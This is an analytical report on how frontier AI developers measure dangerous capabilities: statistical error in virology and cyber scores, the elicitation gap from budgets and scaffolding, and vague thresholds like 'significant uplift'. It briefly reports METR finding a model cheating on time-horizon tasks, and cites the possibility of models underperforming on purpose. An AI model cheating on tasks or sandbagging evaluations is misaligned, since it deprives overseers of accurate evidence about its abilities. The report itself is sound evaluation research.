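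- If METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. This left no data at all for several of the long tasks that were most informative.
- If METR counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours.

Only the intervals reflect random error. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from a decision about whether to count attempts that cheat as successes, which METR would still have to make however many times it ran each task. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to complete it without cheating.

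METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well have been right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

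By then METR was already warning that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the results. Longer tasks can extend the range of the test, but tasks that need human judgement can introduce disagreement between graders, which automatic scoring avoids.

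### Two virology scores

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of its long virology tasks, just above the threshold of 0.80, and random error could easily reverse that result. If the model's true average was 0.81 and the score's standard error was 0.03, the model would score below the threshold in 37% of repeats of the whole test. A reversal would have changed little, since Anthropic was already treating the model as having crossed CB-1.

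A developer that relied on a score of 0.79 to show that a model was below a boundary would have a weaker case. AISI, which has proposed a template for arguing that a system is not capable enough to be dangerous, warns that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

The virology questions with images are a second example. Anthropic rewrote the software that runs them so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, and the order of two models reversed between versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for CB-1.

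That seems reasonable, since all four scores are more than twice Anthropic's threshold of 0.221. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the new software would have moved one model above it and the other below it. The change may come partly from chance and partly from the new settings, and the scores alone don't show how much comes from each. Either way, a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test is too small to establish which of two models has more virology knowledge.

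### The cost of smaller errors

Defenders of these evaluations can reasonably reply that random error is the easiest kind to fix, because spending more money and time reduces it. The main cost of an automated test is computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for each attempt at its network simulation. The 84 attempts needed to distinguish success rates of 30% and 60% could therefore use 8.4 billion tokens. Ruling out a 1% success rate on one simulation would take 299 failed attempts and up to 30 billion tokens. If Anthropic's virology score typically varied by 0.1 from one run to the next, it would take about 270 runs to show with 95% confidence that a measured average of 0.81 reflected a true average above 0.80. A large developer could probably afford any of these for a few important tests.

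Staff time is harder to buy. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. In practice it takes at least one or two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to check runs that look like cheating. Four times as many runs would halve the error from variation between attempts, but reviewers would also have roughly four times as many suspicious runs to check.

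New tasks cost more than new attempts. AISI would need about 24 long tasks to halve the error that comes from having only six. Someone would have to design the other 18, and timing one expert on each would take at least 144 hours, not counting failed attempts or a second expert to check the first. Trials with human participants are even more expensive.

A better test can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur compares two tests. The first is a set of prompts on which a dangerous model would produce harm once in 1,000 tries and an acceptable model once in 2,000. The second is a skilled testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would reduce the odds that the model was dangerous by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from the prompts would take about 4,400 harmless responses. These rates are invented,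 and to estimate how often a real campaign succeeds against dangerous models, evaluators have to try it on a model already known to have the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

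## Why a low score may understate what a model can do

Repeating a test many times shows how well a model does under that test's conditions, but not how well it could do with better instructions, better tools or more computing time. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model showed in a test and what a capable user could get from it, and this gap biases scores downwards.

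The gap between a model's test score and what a user can get out of it depends on the user. A beginner with an afternoon may get less out of a model than the testers did, while a well-funded team with months may get much more. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 2024 work by METR, which found that differences in elicitation changed results on some agentic tasks far more than differences between model versions did. Readers often can't judge how hard the testers tried. Only 21.2% of the academic articles on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited stated whether the testers had switched reasoning on.

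### How far scores move

The simplest thing a tester can change is what the model is told. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at AISI and let them submit up to 999 answers per task. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other, it was told whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, being able to resubmit added about 9 points without feedback and 25 points with it. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, so the 25-point gain may be more relevant to cyberattacks. The 9-point gain may be more relevant to biology, where a result can take weeks. Even 9 points may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer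 was correct, and a real user would have to pick one.

They also gave the models a far larger computing budget than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain from moving from the usual budget to the larger one. Where testers use several budgets, the usual budget is the largest of them.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
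| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of about 11 points either side. The cybersecurity results are a bigger problem for ruling out a capability. On 71 short security challenges, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On AISI's corporate network simulation, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high but incomplete score.

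Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Testing at a fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability by more than it understated the previous model's, so a developer who measured the gap on an older model can't assume the same correction applies to a new one. Comparisons between the two models also become less accurate, because the errors don't cancel out.

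Scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and decides what it sees at each step, can matter more than the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points excluding runs broken by a software defect, or 14 points counting those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The comparison is imperfect because the simplest scaffold had different tools, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were missing some runs.

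These changes may affect models' rankings less than their absolute scores, which developers need to place a model in a tier. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds, in which the order of the models stayed stable but their absolute scores became harder to predict.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, provides a starker example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard scaffold, which lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The second result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second scaffold when its reasoning effort was set to none. A tester who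 had kept the standard scaffold and increased the reasoning effort would have missed most of the improvement.

Testers may also discover such improvements only after a model's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released to the public. Turning on two settings, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history, tripled the score without any change to the model. In one game where no leading model had solved anything beyond the first level, it solved all six levels. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look for a higher score on a benchmark of puzzle games. On a dangerous capability evaluation, a higher score may lead to expensive safeguards, so a developer has less commercial reason to investigate a low one.

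Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of tasks, can also raise scores, but it need not change a model's tier. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing for the biology tasks and practice challenges for the security ones. After this training, gpt-oss still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the larger model did not reach High, even when trained with OpenAI's own software. Few attackers could have trained it better at the time, but people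 who have downloaded the model can keep applying new methods to it.

Refusals can also make a score understate what a model can do, and testing a helpful-only version does not remove them entirely. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version it used for Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic does not quantify the effect on scores, but it believes this did not significantly alter its conclusions.

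### The argument that tests cannot set an upper bound

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, drew a general conclusion from results of this kind in December 2024. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that evaluations can establish what a model is at least able to do but can never establish the most it could do. Their reasoning runs as follows:

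1. A success shows that a model has an ability. A failure shows only that the testers' methods did not produce a success.
2. No principled method tells testers whether they have drawn out a model's abilities as fully as possible.
3. More training, new scaffolding or a new way of interacting with the model could turn failure into success. On a 2024 security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.
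4. Models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that has some of the skills a dangerous task requires, or that narrowly fails at each of them, might pick up the rest during use.
5. A failure to elicit an ability is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

Testers seem to have no way of knowing when they have elicited everything a model can do, as Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge. The jump from 5% to 100% shows that elicitation can greatly raise a score, but not that a comparable jump is always possible. Using more than 600 times the usual number of tokens changed HealthBench scores by only a third of a point, and gpt-oss remained below o3 despite OpenAI's best efforts.

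The other steps don't fully support the last one. Nobody can prove that a better method doesn't exist, but a failure can still be strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a model with the ability would have been to fail the same test. If testers have tried several good methods and the task was much easier than the feared one, that probability may be very low. But as Kaur observed, developers almost never report it. Barnett and Thiergart's criticism of current practice is therefore better supported than their claim that thorough testing could never supply this evidence.

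Barnett and Thiergart also concede that testers who are better than any attacker at eliciting a model's abilities could in principle show that it adds no risk of misuse. A malicious person can use only the abilities that people are able to elicit. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. If someone steals or publishes the model's files, attackers can use many of the testers' methods, and the testers lose much of their advantage. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or draw out too little ability. Their argument is stronger for an AI system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make its failures even weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

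### Matching a plausible attacker

For weak models, the usual reply is that a large safety margin leaves room for the higher scores that better elicitation might produce. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that developers can already make reasonable arguments of this kind, but doubts that these will remain the main way to show that a model is safe. If capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will have to base their arguments on safeguards instead.

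Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer another reply, which limits how much elicitation developers should have to do. They say testers should look for the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They consider requiring more effort than an attacker would make, after adjusting for quality, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. They write that the appropriate amount "remains an open question".

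Developers have started to write this principle into their policies without specifying the amount of resources involved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework that requires testers to extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those available to the actors in each threat model. The assessment gave this part of the framework 75% and noted that the framework should give more detail on the resources those actors are assumed to have and the computing power used for fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider can't check whether the testers met the standard.

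Elicitation also needs to be more thorough at higher tiers. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of adding unacceptable cyber risk. They say that limited elicitation may be enough when the feared attacker is unsophisticated, but that more sophisticated attackers call for a more thorough effort. CB-1 concerns people with basic training and CB-2 concerns a well-funded team, so elicitation that is good enough at the CB-1 boundary could be inadequate at the CB-2 boundary, even for the same model.

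Goemans and colleagues describe a procedure for the most demanding cases. Testers revise their prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning on a practice set of tasks until the model no longer fails for superficial reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. They document the process, and independent reviewers examine the report and transcripts of individual runs. A developer can further support its case by following outside guidelines and monitoring what other people achieve with similar models.

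This answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's complaint, because it replaces an impossible standard (the best elicitation that could ever exist) with one that reviewers can check, but it does not remove the uncertainty. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret and that a state might have better training data than the testers. They suggest setting capability thresholds conservatively to allow for this. Satisfying the stopping rule can also take a lot of compute. On AISI's short security challenges, all ten models were still improving with more tokens at 50 million tokens per attempt, so a tester who stopped there would not have found how well they could do with more.

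### The RNA design task

One of Anthropic's CB-2 tests for Mythos 5.1 shows how a choice of budget can be disputed. Dyno Therapeutics supplied a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed type of experiment. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

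According to Anthropic, these participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and made eight attempts. Anthropic had set two thresholds in advance: an average above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and an average above the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design. Its average prediction score was also above the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human prediction.

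An outside review of the public evidence, published in September 2026, objected that the model may have had too few resources. It estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times as much. The reviewers compared the $50 price of a million tokens with a wage of about $150 to $250 an hour for such a researcher. At those rates, a person working the full two to three hours would have cost 6 to 15 times as much as one of the model's attempts, so the reviewers' range is, if anything, low. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with computing time, or justify the budget it had chosen.

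Comparing a model with a person at equal cost is a sensible way to ask whether the model is as good as the person. It is less useful for ruling out CB-2, because the team in that threat model could afford far more than $50 of computing or a day of an expert's time. The budget looks very small compared with what such a team would spend on the problem.

Anthropic's own results suggest that the first set-up did not bring out everything Mythos 5.1 could do. In a second condition, Anthropic gave each model two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with their scores. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. The design doesn't separate the effect of the larger budget from the effect of the reports, and Anthropic does not compare these results with those of the human participants, who had no earlier attempts to learn from. On FrontierMath,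 McFadyen and colleagues also started with one million tokens, and scores rose by about 12 points when they raised the budget to ten million, but a biological design task may not show a similar gain.

A higher score would probably not have changed the model's tier. Anthropic treats the RNA task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for the ability to design novel biological sequences. Mythos 5.1 had already matched the best people in the job market on this task. The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. The decision depended much more on specialists' judgements of the model's ideas and strategy.

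### Red teaming with a weaker version

Elicitation was a more serious problem for those judgements. The specialists generally used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic suspects had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the final model. Anthropic says similar weaknesses were easy to see in the final model too, and that the difference "modestly" reduces its confidence in its assessment. It is working on a remedy.

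Testing a helpful-only version therefore removes one source of underestimation but may introduce another. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 partly because of the model's poor calibration and lack of novel ideas, and it says both problems may have been worse in the version the specialists saw. The automated CB-2 tests don't have this problem, because Anthropic ran them on the final model.

More skilled users might have got more out of either version. Anthropic's science fellows, who joined the red teaming for the first time, found that they had to draw on their expertise to frame questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is challenging and error-prone even for researchers with long experience of language models. In support of its conclusion, it reports that better prompts and scaffolding partly corrected the model's failings, but that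 gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort. Gaps that remain after several attempts to fix them are much better evidence of a model's limits than a single low score, although the hypothetical team in the CB-2 threat model could keep trying for longer.

### Far from a boundary and close to it

How much this matters depends on how far a model's score is below the next tier boundary. On the invented test with boundaries at 40 and 60, suppose that better elicitation could add up to 12 points, roughly the average gain on FrontierMath. A model that scores 15 would stay in the lowest tier even with all 12 points added, but a model that scores 35 could belong in the middle tier. If the gap could be as large as the 28 points that Starace measured for one model, the model that scores 35 could belong in any of the three tiers.

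The gap between measured and actual capability usually makes scores too low, so it matters less once a model has crossed a boundary. Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, and stronger elicitation could only have confirmed that. The same uncertainty directly affects the CB-2 decision, which rests on what the model failed to do.

Developers could publish how scores change with effort, which would make it easier to judge whether a low score understates what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability over a range of computing budgets, with the test conditions stated, instead of a single number. If scores level off well below a tier boundary, that supports ruling the capability out, at least for the methods tried. If they are still rising towards the boundary when the budget runs out, the testers have found only a lower bound on the model's capability.

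## What "significant uplift" and similar wording leave open

Even when a model's score is precise, someone has to decide whether it meets the wording of the threshold before the model can be placed in a tier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wording should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same decision about a model. Many current thresholds don't define how much help is enough or what to compare it with, and few specify which test results would show that a model has crossed them.

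### How much help is enough

In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the biology thresholds of six of its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the Forum, all six describe the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that this ambiguity leaves developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable and how much should trigger further action. It adds that this subjectivity may make it hard to compare companies' safety benchmarks, and suggests that the field agree on what "significant" means.

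The word "substantial" can refer to effects of very different sizes. In its early biology tests, Anthropic set a yellow line at a 25-point increase in accuracy and a red line at which a non-expert would perform as well as an expert. It described the red line as a substantial lowering of barriers. Raman and colleagues use "substantial" for an effect about the size of the yellow line, and call the red line "severe". If a model raised novices' accuracy by 40 points but still left them well short of experts, its effect would be substantial for Raman and colleagues but not for Anthropic.

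Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found similar wording in thresholds for cyberattacks. They warn that a threshold defined this flexibly could shift as models improve and fail to trigger safeguards when a model needs them.

### Uplift for whom, over what, and on which task

Even an exact definition of "significant" would not fully define "significant uplift", because uplift also depends on who receives the help and what they could have used instead. The companies' biology thresholds of May 2025 differed on both.

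| Developer | Who receives the help | What they could have used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic scientific or technical training, funding and up to a year | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources |
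| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

Suppose that 10% of novices could finish a proxy task with 2021 tools, 25% with today's tools, and 30% with a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2021 tools but raises it by only a fifth compared with today's. Two evaluators who agree on all three percentages could therefore disagree about whether the uplift is significant.

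The Frontier Model Forum sees advantages and disadvantages in both choices. If the baseline is fixed to a particular year, developers can't hide a dangerous rise in ability by comparing each model with ever better tools, but the comparison may become less relevant as the world changes. Jackson and colleagues are more worried about comparisons with existing AI models, which could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If five successive models each raised novices' success rate by 5 points, none might seem significant compared with the one before, but together they would add 25 points.

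Thresholds also differ in the tasks they cover. Anthropic's threshold at the time covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with any one of these could be enough. Amazon's required that a non-expert be able to produce and deploy one reliably. A model that helped only with production could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. Jackson and colleagues point out that some cybersecurity thresholds refer to automated attacks on well-defended targets without stating whether a novice or an expert is directing the model. A developer that tests only with novices may underestimate what an expert could do with it.

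### From a test score to a threshold

Even if evaluators agree on how much help counts as significant and what to compare it with, they still need a rule for deciding whether test results meet the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because one evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive, but it says the right combination remains unclear. Anthropic, for example, has no formula for deciding whether Mythos 5.1's scores on the long virology tasks show that it can "significantly help".

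An early Anthropic test of autonomy, the ability to work without supervision, shows how much such a rule can matter. A model reached the warning line if it passed at least half of five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Passing a task required at least one success in ten attempts. If its attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 10% of the time would reach the line in about 77% of tests. If passing a task had required five successes in ten attempts, the same model would almost never have reached the line. Anthropic later acknowledged that its first policy was also ambiguous about whether replacing the specified autonomy tasks required changing the policy.

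Two evaluators could accept every score in the ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 and still choose different tiers. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic's upper threshold in 2025 was substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme, and one of its examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". The evaluators could disagree about whether saving experts meaningful time is a substantial acceleration, and therefore about whether the model belongs in the higher tier. More tests of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the rating means.

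### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI says that existing risks grow at its High threshold and a qualitatively new threat appears at its Critical threshold, but its detailed definitions are less clear-cut.

In biology, the High tier concerns novices and known threats. A model can reach the Critical tier by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, which changes the person, the threat and the standard of help. It can also reach Critical by completing the whole technical process without human intervention, even for a known threat.

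Testers can observe autonomy more easily than novelty, because they can record every time a person has to step in. Deciding whether a threat is novel takes expert judgement, since most new designs reuse parts of old ones.

In cybersecurity, much of the difference between High and Critical is one of degree. In the definitions Jackson and colleagues compare, a model is High if it can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The definitions don't specify how many systems count as many or what separates a hardened target from a reasonably hardened one. A model that succeeded against three out of ten such systems could be classified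 as either High or Critical.

The other criterion for Critical in cybersecurity requires a different kind of ability. The model must devise and carry out a novel attack strategy when given only a high-level goal. As with other capabilities, testers could establish this ability with one clear success, but ruling it out would be much harder.

Microsoft's cyber thresholds overlap even more. A model is rated high if it gives a person with low to medium skill meaningful uplift in carrying out highly destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of exploitable flaws. It is rated critical if it gives a person with low skill meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. If a model helped a low-skilled person find and exploit a major new flaw, one evaluator could rate it high and another critical, both citing the framework.

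### Meta's high and critical

Meta puts a model in its high tier if the model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry out the whole scenario. A model is critical if it uniquely enables at least one scenario. Meta also requires the outcome to be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved with existing tools at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost.

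One objection is that the high and critical tiers may not differ in practice. People have already carried out attacks with biological weapons. If a model makes such an attack cheaper, someone who couldn't afford it before could now carry it out. The model would then count as critical, because it uniquely enabled the attack at that budget. By this reasoning, any model that gives real uplift towards an already achievable attack would be critical.

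The objection works only if the evaluator can choose the budget after seeing the result. The two tiers would be distinct if Meta fixed the attacker, scale and cost in advance. A model that cut the cost from ten times the attacker's budget to twice that budget would then give significant uplift without enabling the attack. However, one of Meta's cyber scenarios describes an attack that costs "significantly less" than equivalent black-market services, or that takes a short time. Meta gives no figure for either, so evaluators can still disagree about whether a model enables the scenario or only brings it closer.

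Testing for Meta's critical tier may also be harder than the word "enables" suggests. The scenario includes every step of an attack, so a model's success on one step shows uplift but doesn't show that an attacker could complete the rest.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

CB-2 differs from CB-1 in who receives the help (a well-funded team), the weapon (a novel one) and the standard of help (replacing scarce expertise). A model must be much more capable to meet all three conditions than to meet one, so the two thresholds are probably far apart. But the definitions give little guidance about a model that meets only some of the conditions. For example, neither definition would exactly fit a model that greatly helped an expert team make a known weapon.

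Anthropic has changed the upper threshold more than once. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the May 2026 change, says the previous wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. According to the record, Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change. Anthropic's own account says it revised the threshold to track the threat model more closely.

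The new wording makes a case like Mythos 5.1 easier to decide. An expert who saves meaningful time by using the model still has to supply the expertise, so it is now hard to argue that a model rated 2 has crossed the threshold. On a plain reading, the new threshold is also higher, because a model can assist an expert team without replacing a world-leading specialist. Removing ambiguity from a threshold can therefore also raise it, even if the company believes it only clarified what it meant.

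"Functionally substitute" also seems to describe a difference in kind, but Anthropic's main evidence about it comes from the specialists' ratings. The specialists still have to decide how close the model comes to a world-leading expert and how many of the expert's tasks it would have to perform. It could be difficult to tell which tier a rating of 3 belongs in.

Even if a model is clearly in the wrong tier, some of its safeguards might be unaffected. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to apply at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The two tiers therefore have the same minimum protections, although the upper tier may require them for more uses.

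Defining the upper tier only by new kinds of threat would also exclude a model that devised no new attacks but made familiar ones so cheap that they caused enormous damage. Jackson and colleagues argue that developers pay too much attention to novel capabilities and may miss gradual changes in common attacks.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, the organisation SaferAI tried to measure how specific these policies were. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

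The assessment covers thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI scored highest in this part with 28%, and the median was 17%. A framework combining every company's best practices would have scored only 39%, the lowest such score among the assessment's four parts. Companies therefore had less to gain from copying one another here than in areas such as governance.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI scored 50% for thresholds described in words, the highest score of any company. Google DeepMind scored 25%, partly because most of its risk areas then had a single level. On numerical thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. As an example of the problem, SaferAI cited the phrase "meaningful uplift" used without explaining what counts as meaningful. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards that its safeguards against misuse had to meet.

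These low scores don't show that the companies' tests are poor. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, not at system cards, where developers describe many of their tests and pass marks. It also scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A ladder of tiers could score higher than a single level even if no test could tell the tiers apart. The results also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it assessed, G42's.

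SaferAI's scoring has a weakness similar to that of the thresholds. A framework scores 25% on a criterion it "partially" addresses and 50% on one it "moderately" addresses. SaferAI acknowledges that the line between these is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. It had several researchers review the scores and published the reasoning behind each one, so readers can at least see where they would have judged differently.

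### Replacing words with numbers

Some developers have tried to put figures in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues report that the AI company Magic set one at a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. To apply it, Magic would need to know what such attacks cost now. Another part of the same threshold specifies a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing, but describes the required likelihood of success only as a "substantial chance."

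Companies have dropped other figures. OpenAI's first framework treated a model as high risk if it more than doubled the speed of important cyber tasks, but the company later removed this for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish. SaferAI reports that a draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds and that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that the results caused the change, but an exact threshold makes it obvious when a company has passed it and then dropped it.

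Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a general measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

They recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as an uplift of at least fivefold (U ≥ 5), and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They argue that developers currently measure uplift in incompatible ways and that a ratio would allow comparisons across tasks.

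The highest possible ratio, though, depends on how many people succeed without the model. If 30% can complete a task without it, U can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone succeeds with it. A fivefold uplift is possible only when no more than 20% succeed without help. The ratio also depends on where a scale starts. A rise from 1 to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 gives a ratio of 3, but the equivalent rise on a scale from 0 to 4, from 0 to 2, gives an infinite ratio.

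Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model lets people do something they could not do before, and they say it deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, it may instead reflect chance. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of succeeding with or without the model, and a trial has 20 people in each group. There is a 23% chance that nobody succeeds without the model and at least one person succeeds with it, which would make the measured uplift infinite even though the model had no effect.

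Raman and colleagues use absolute changes instead. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage by at least 25 percentage points, or raised ratings of a plan's accuracy or completeness by the same amount. For other measures that compare people with experts, the model has to bring non-experts at least halfway to expert level and improve their results by at least 10 points. They chose these figures partly to leave a safety margin below the more dangerous level they call severe.

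The next table applies each rule to three invented sets of results. Raman and colleagues intend their two rules for different kinds of measures, so an evaluator would not normally apply both to the same measure.

| Without the model | With the model | Experts | Fivefold uplift? | At least 25 points? | Halfway to expert level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 80% | Yes | No | No |
| 40% | 68% | 90% | No | Yes | Yes |
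| 50% | 66% | 80% | No | No | Yes |

Each rule gives an exact answer, but the answer depends on which rule is used. A sixfold increase from a very low starting point may matter a great deal if many people would attempt the attack, while an increase of 28 points may matter more if few would. The numbers alone are not enough to determine which risk is worse.

A numerical threshold also leaves open how to treat random error. Raman and colleagues say a developer could check whether the average measured uplift is below the threshold, or whether the top of its confidence interval is. If the threshold is 25 points, a measured uplift of 20 points with an interval from 10 to 30 would pass the first test but fail the second. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to a larger study. If success rose from 40% to 60%, a study would need about 520 people in each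 group to show with 95% confidence that the true uplift was below 25 points.

### Twice as fast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on a quantity that is hard to define. In 2025, the company's policy referred to a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems scale up. Under version 3.0, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

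Anthropic reports that readers thought the sentence could refer to doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, specifies the first meaning.

The difference could be large. Suppose progress depended on both researchers and computing power, and rose with the square root of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would then speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the rate of progress would take a fourfold increase in productivity. A model could therefore have crossed the threshold under one reading and still be far from it under the other.

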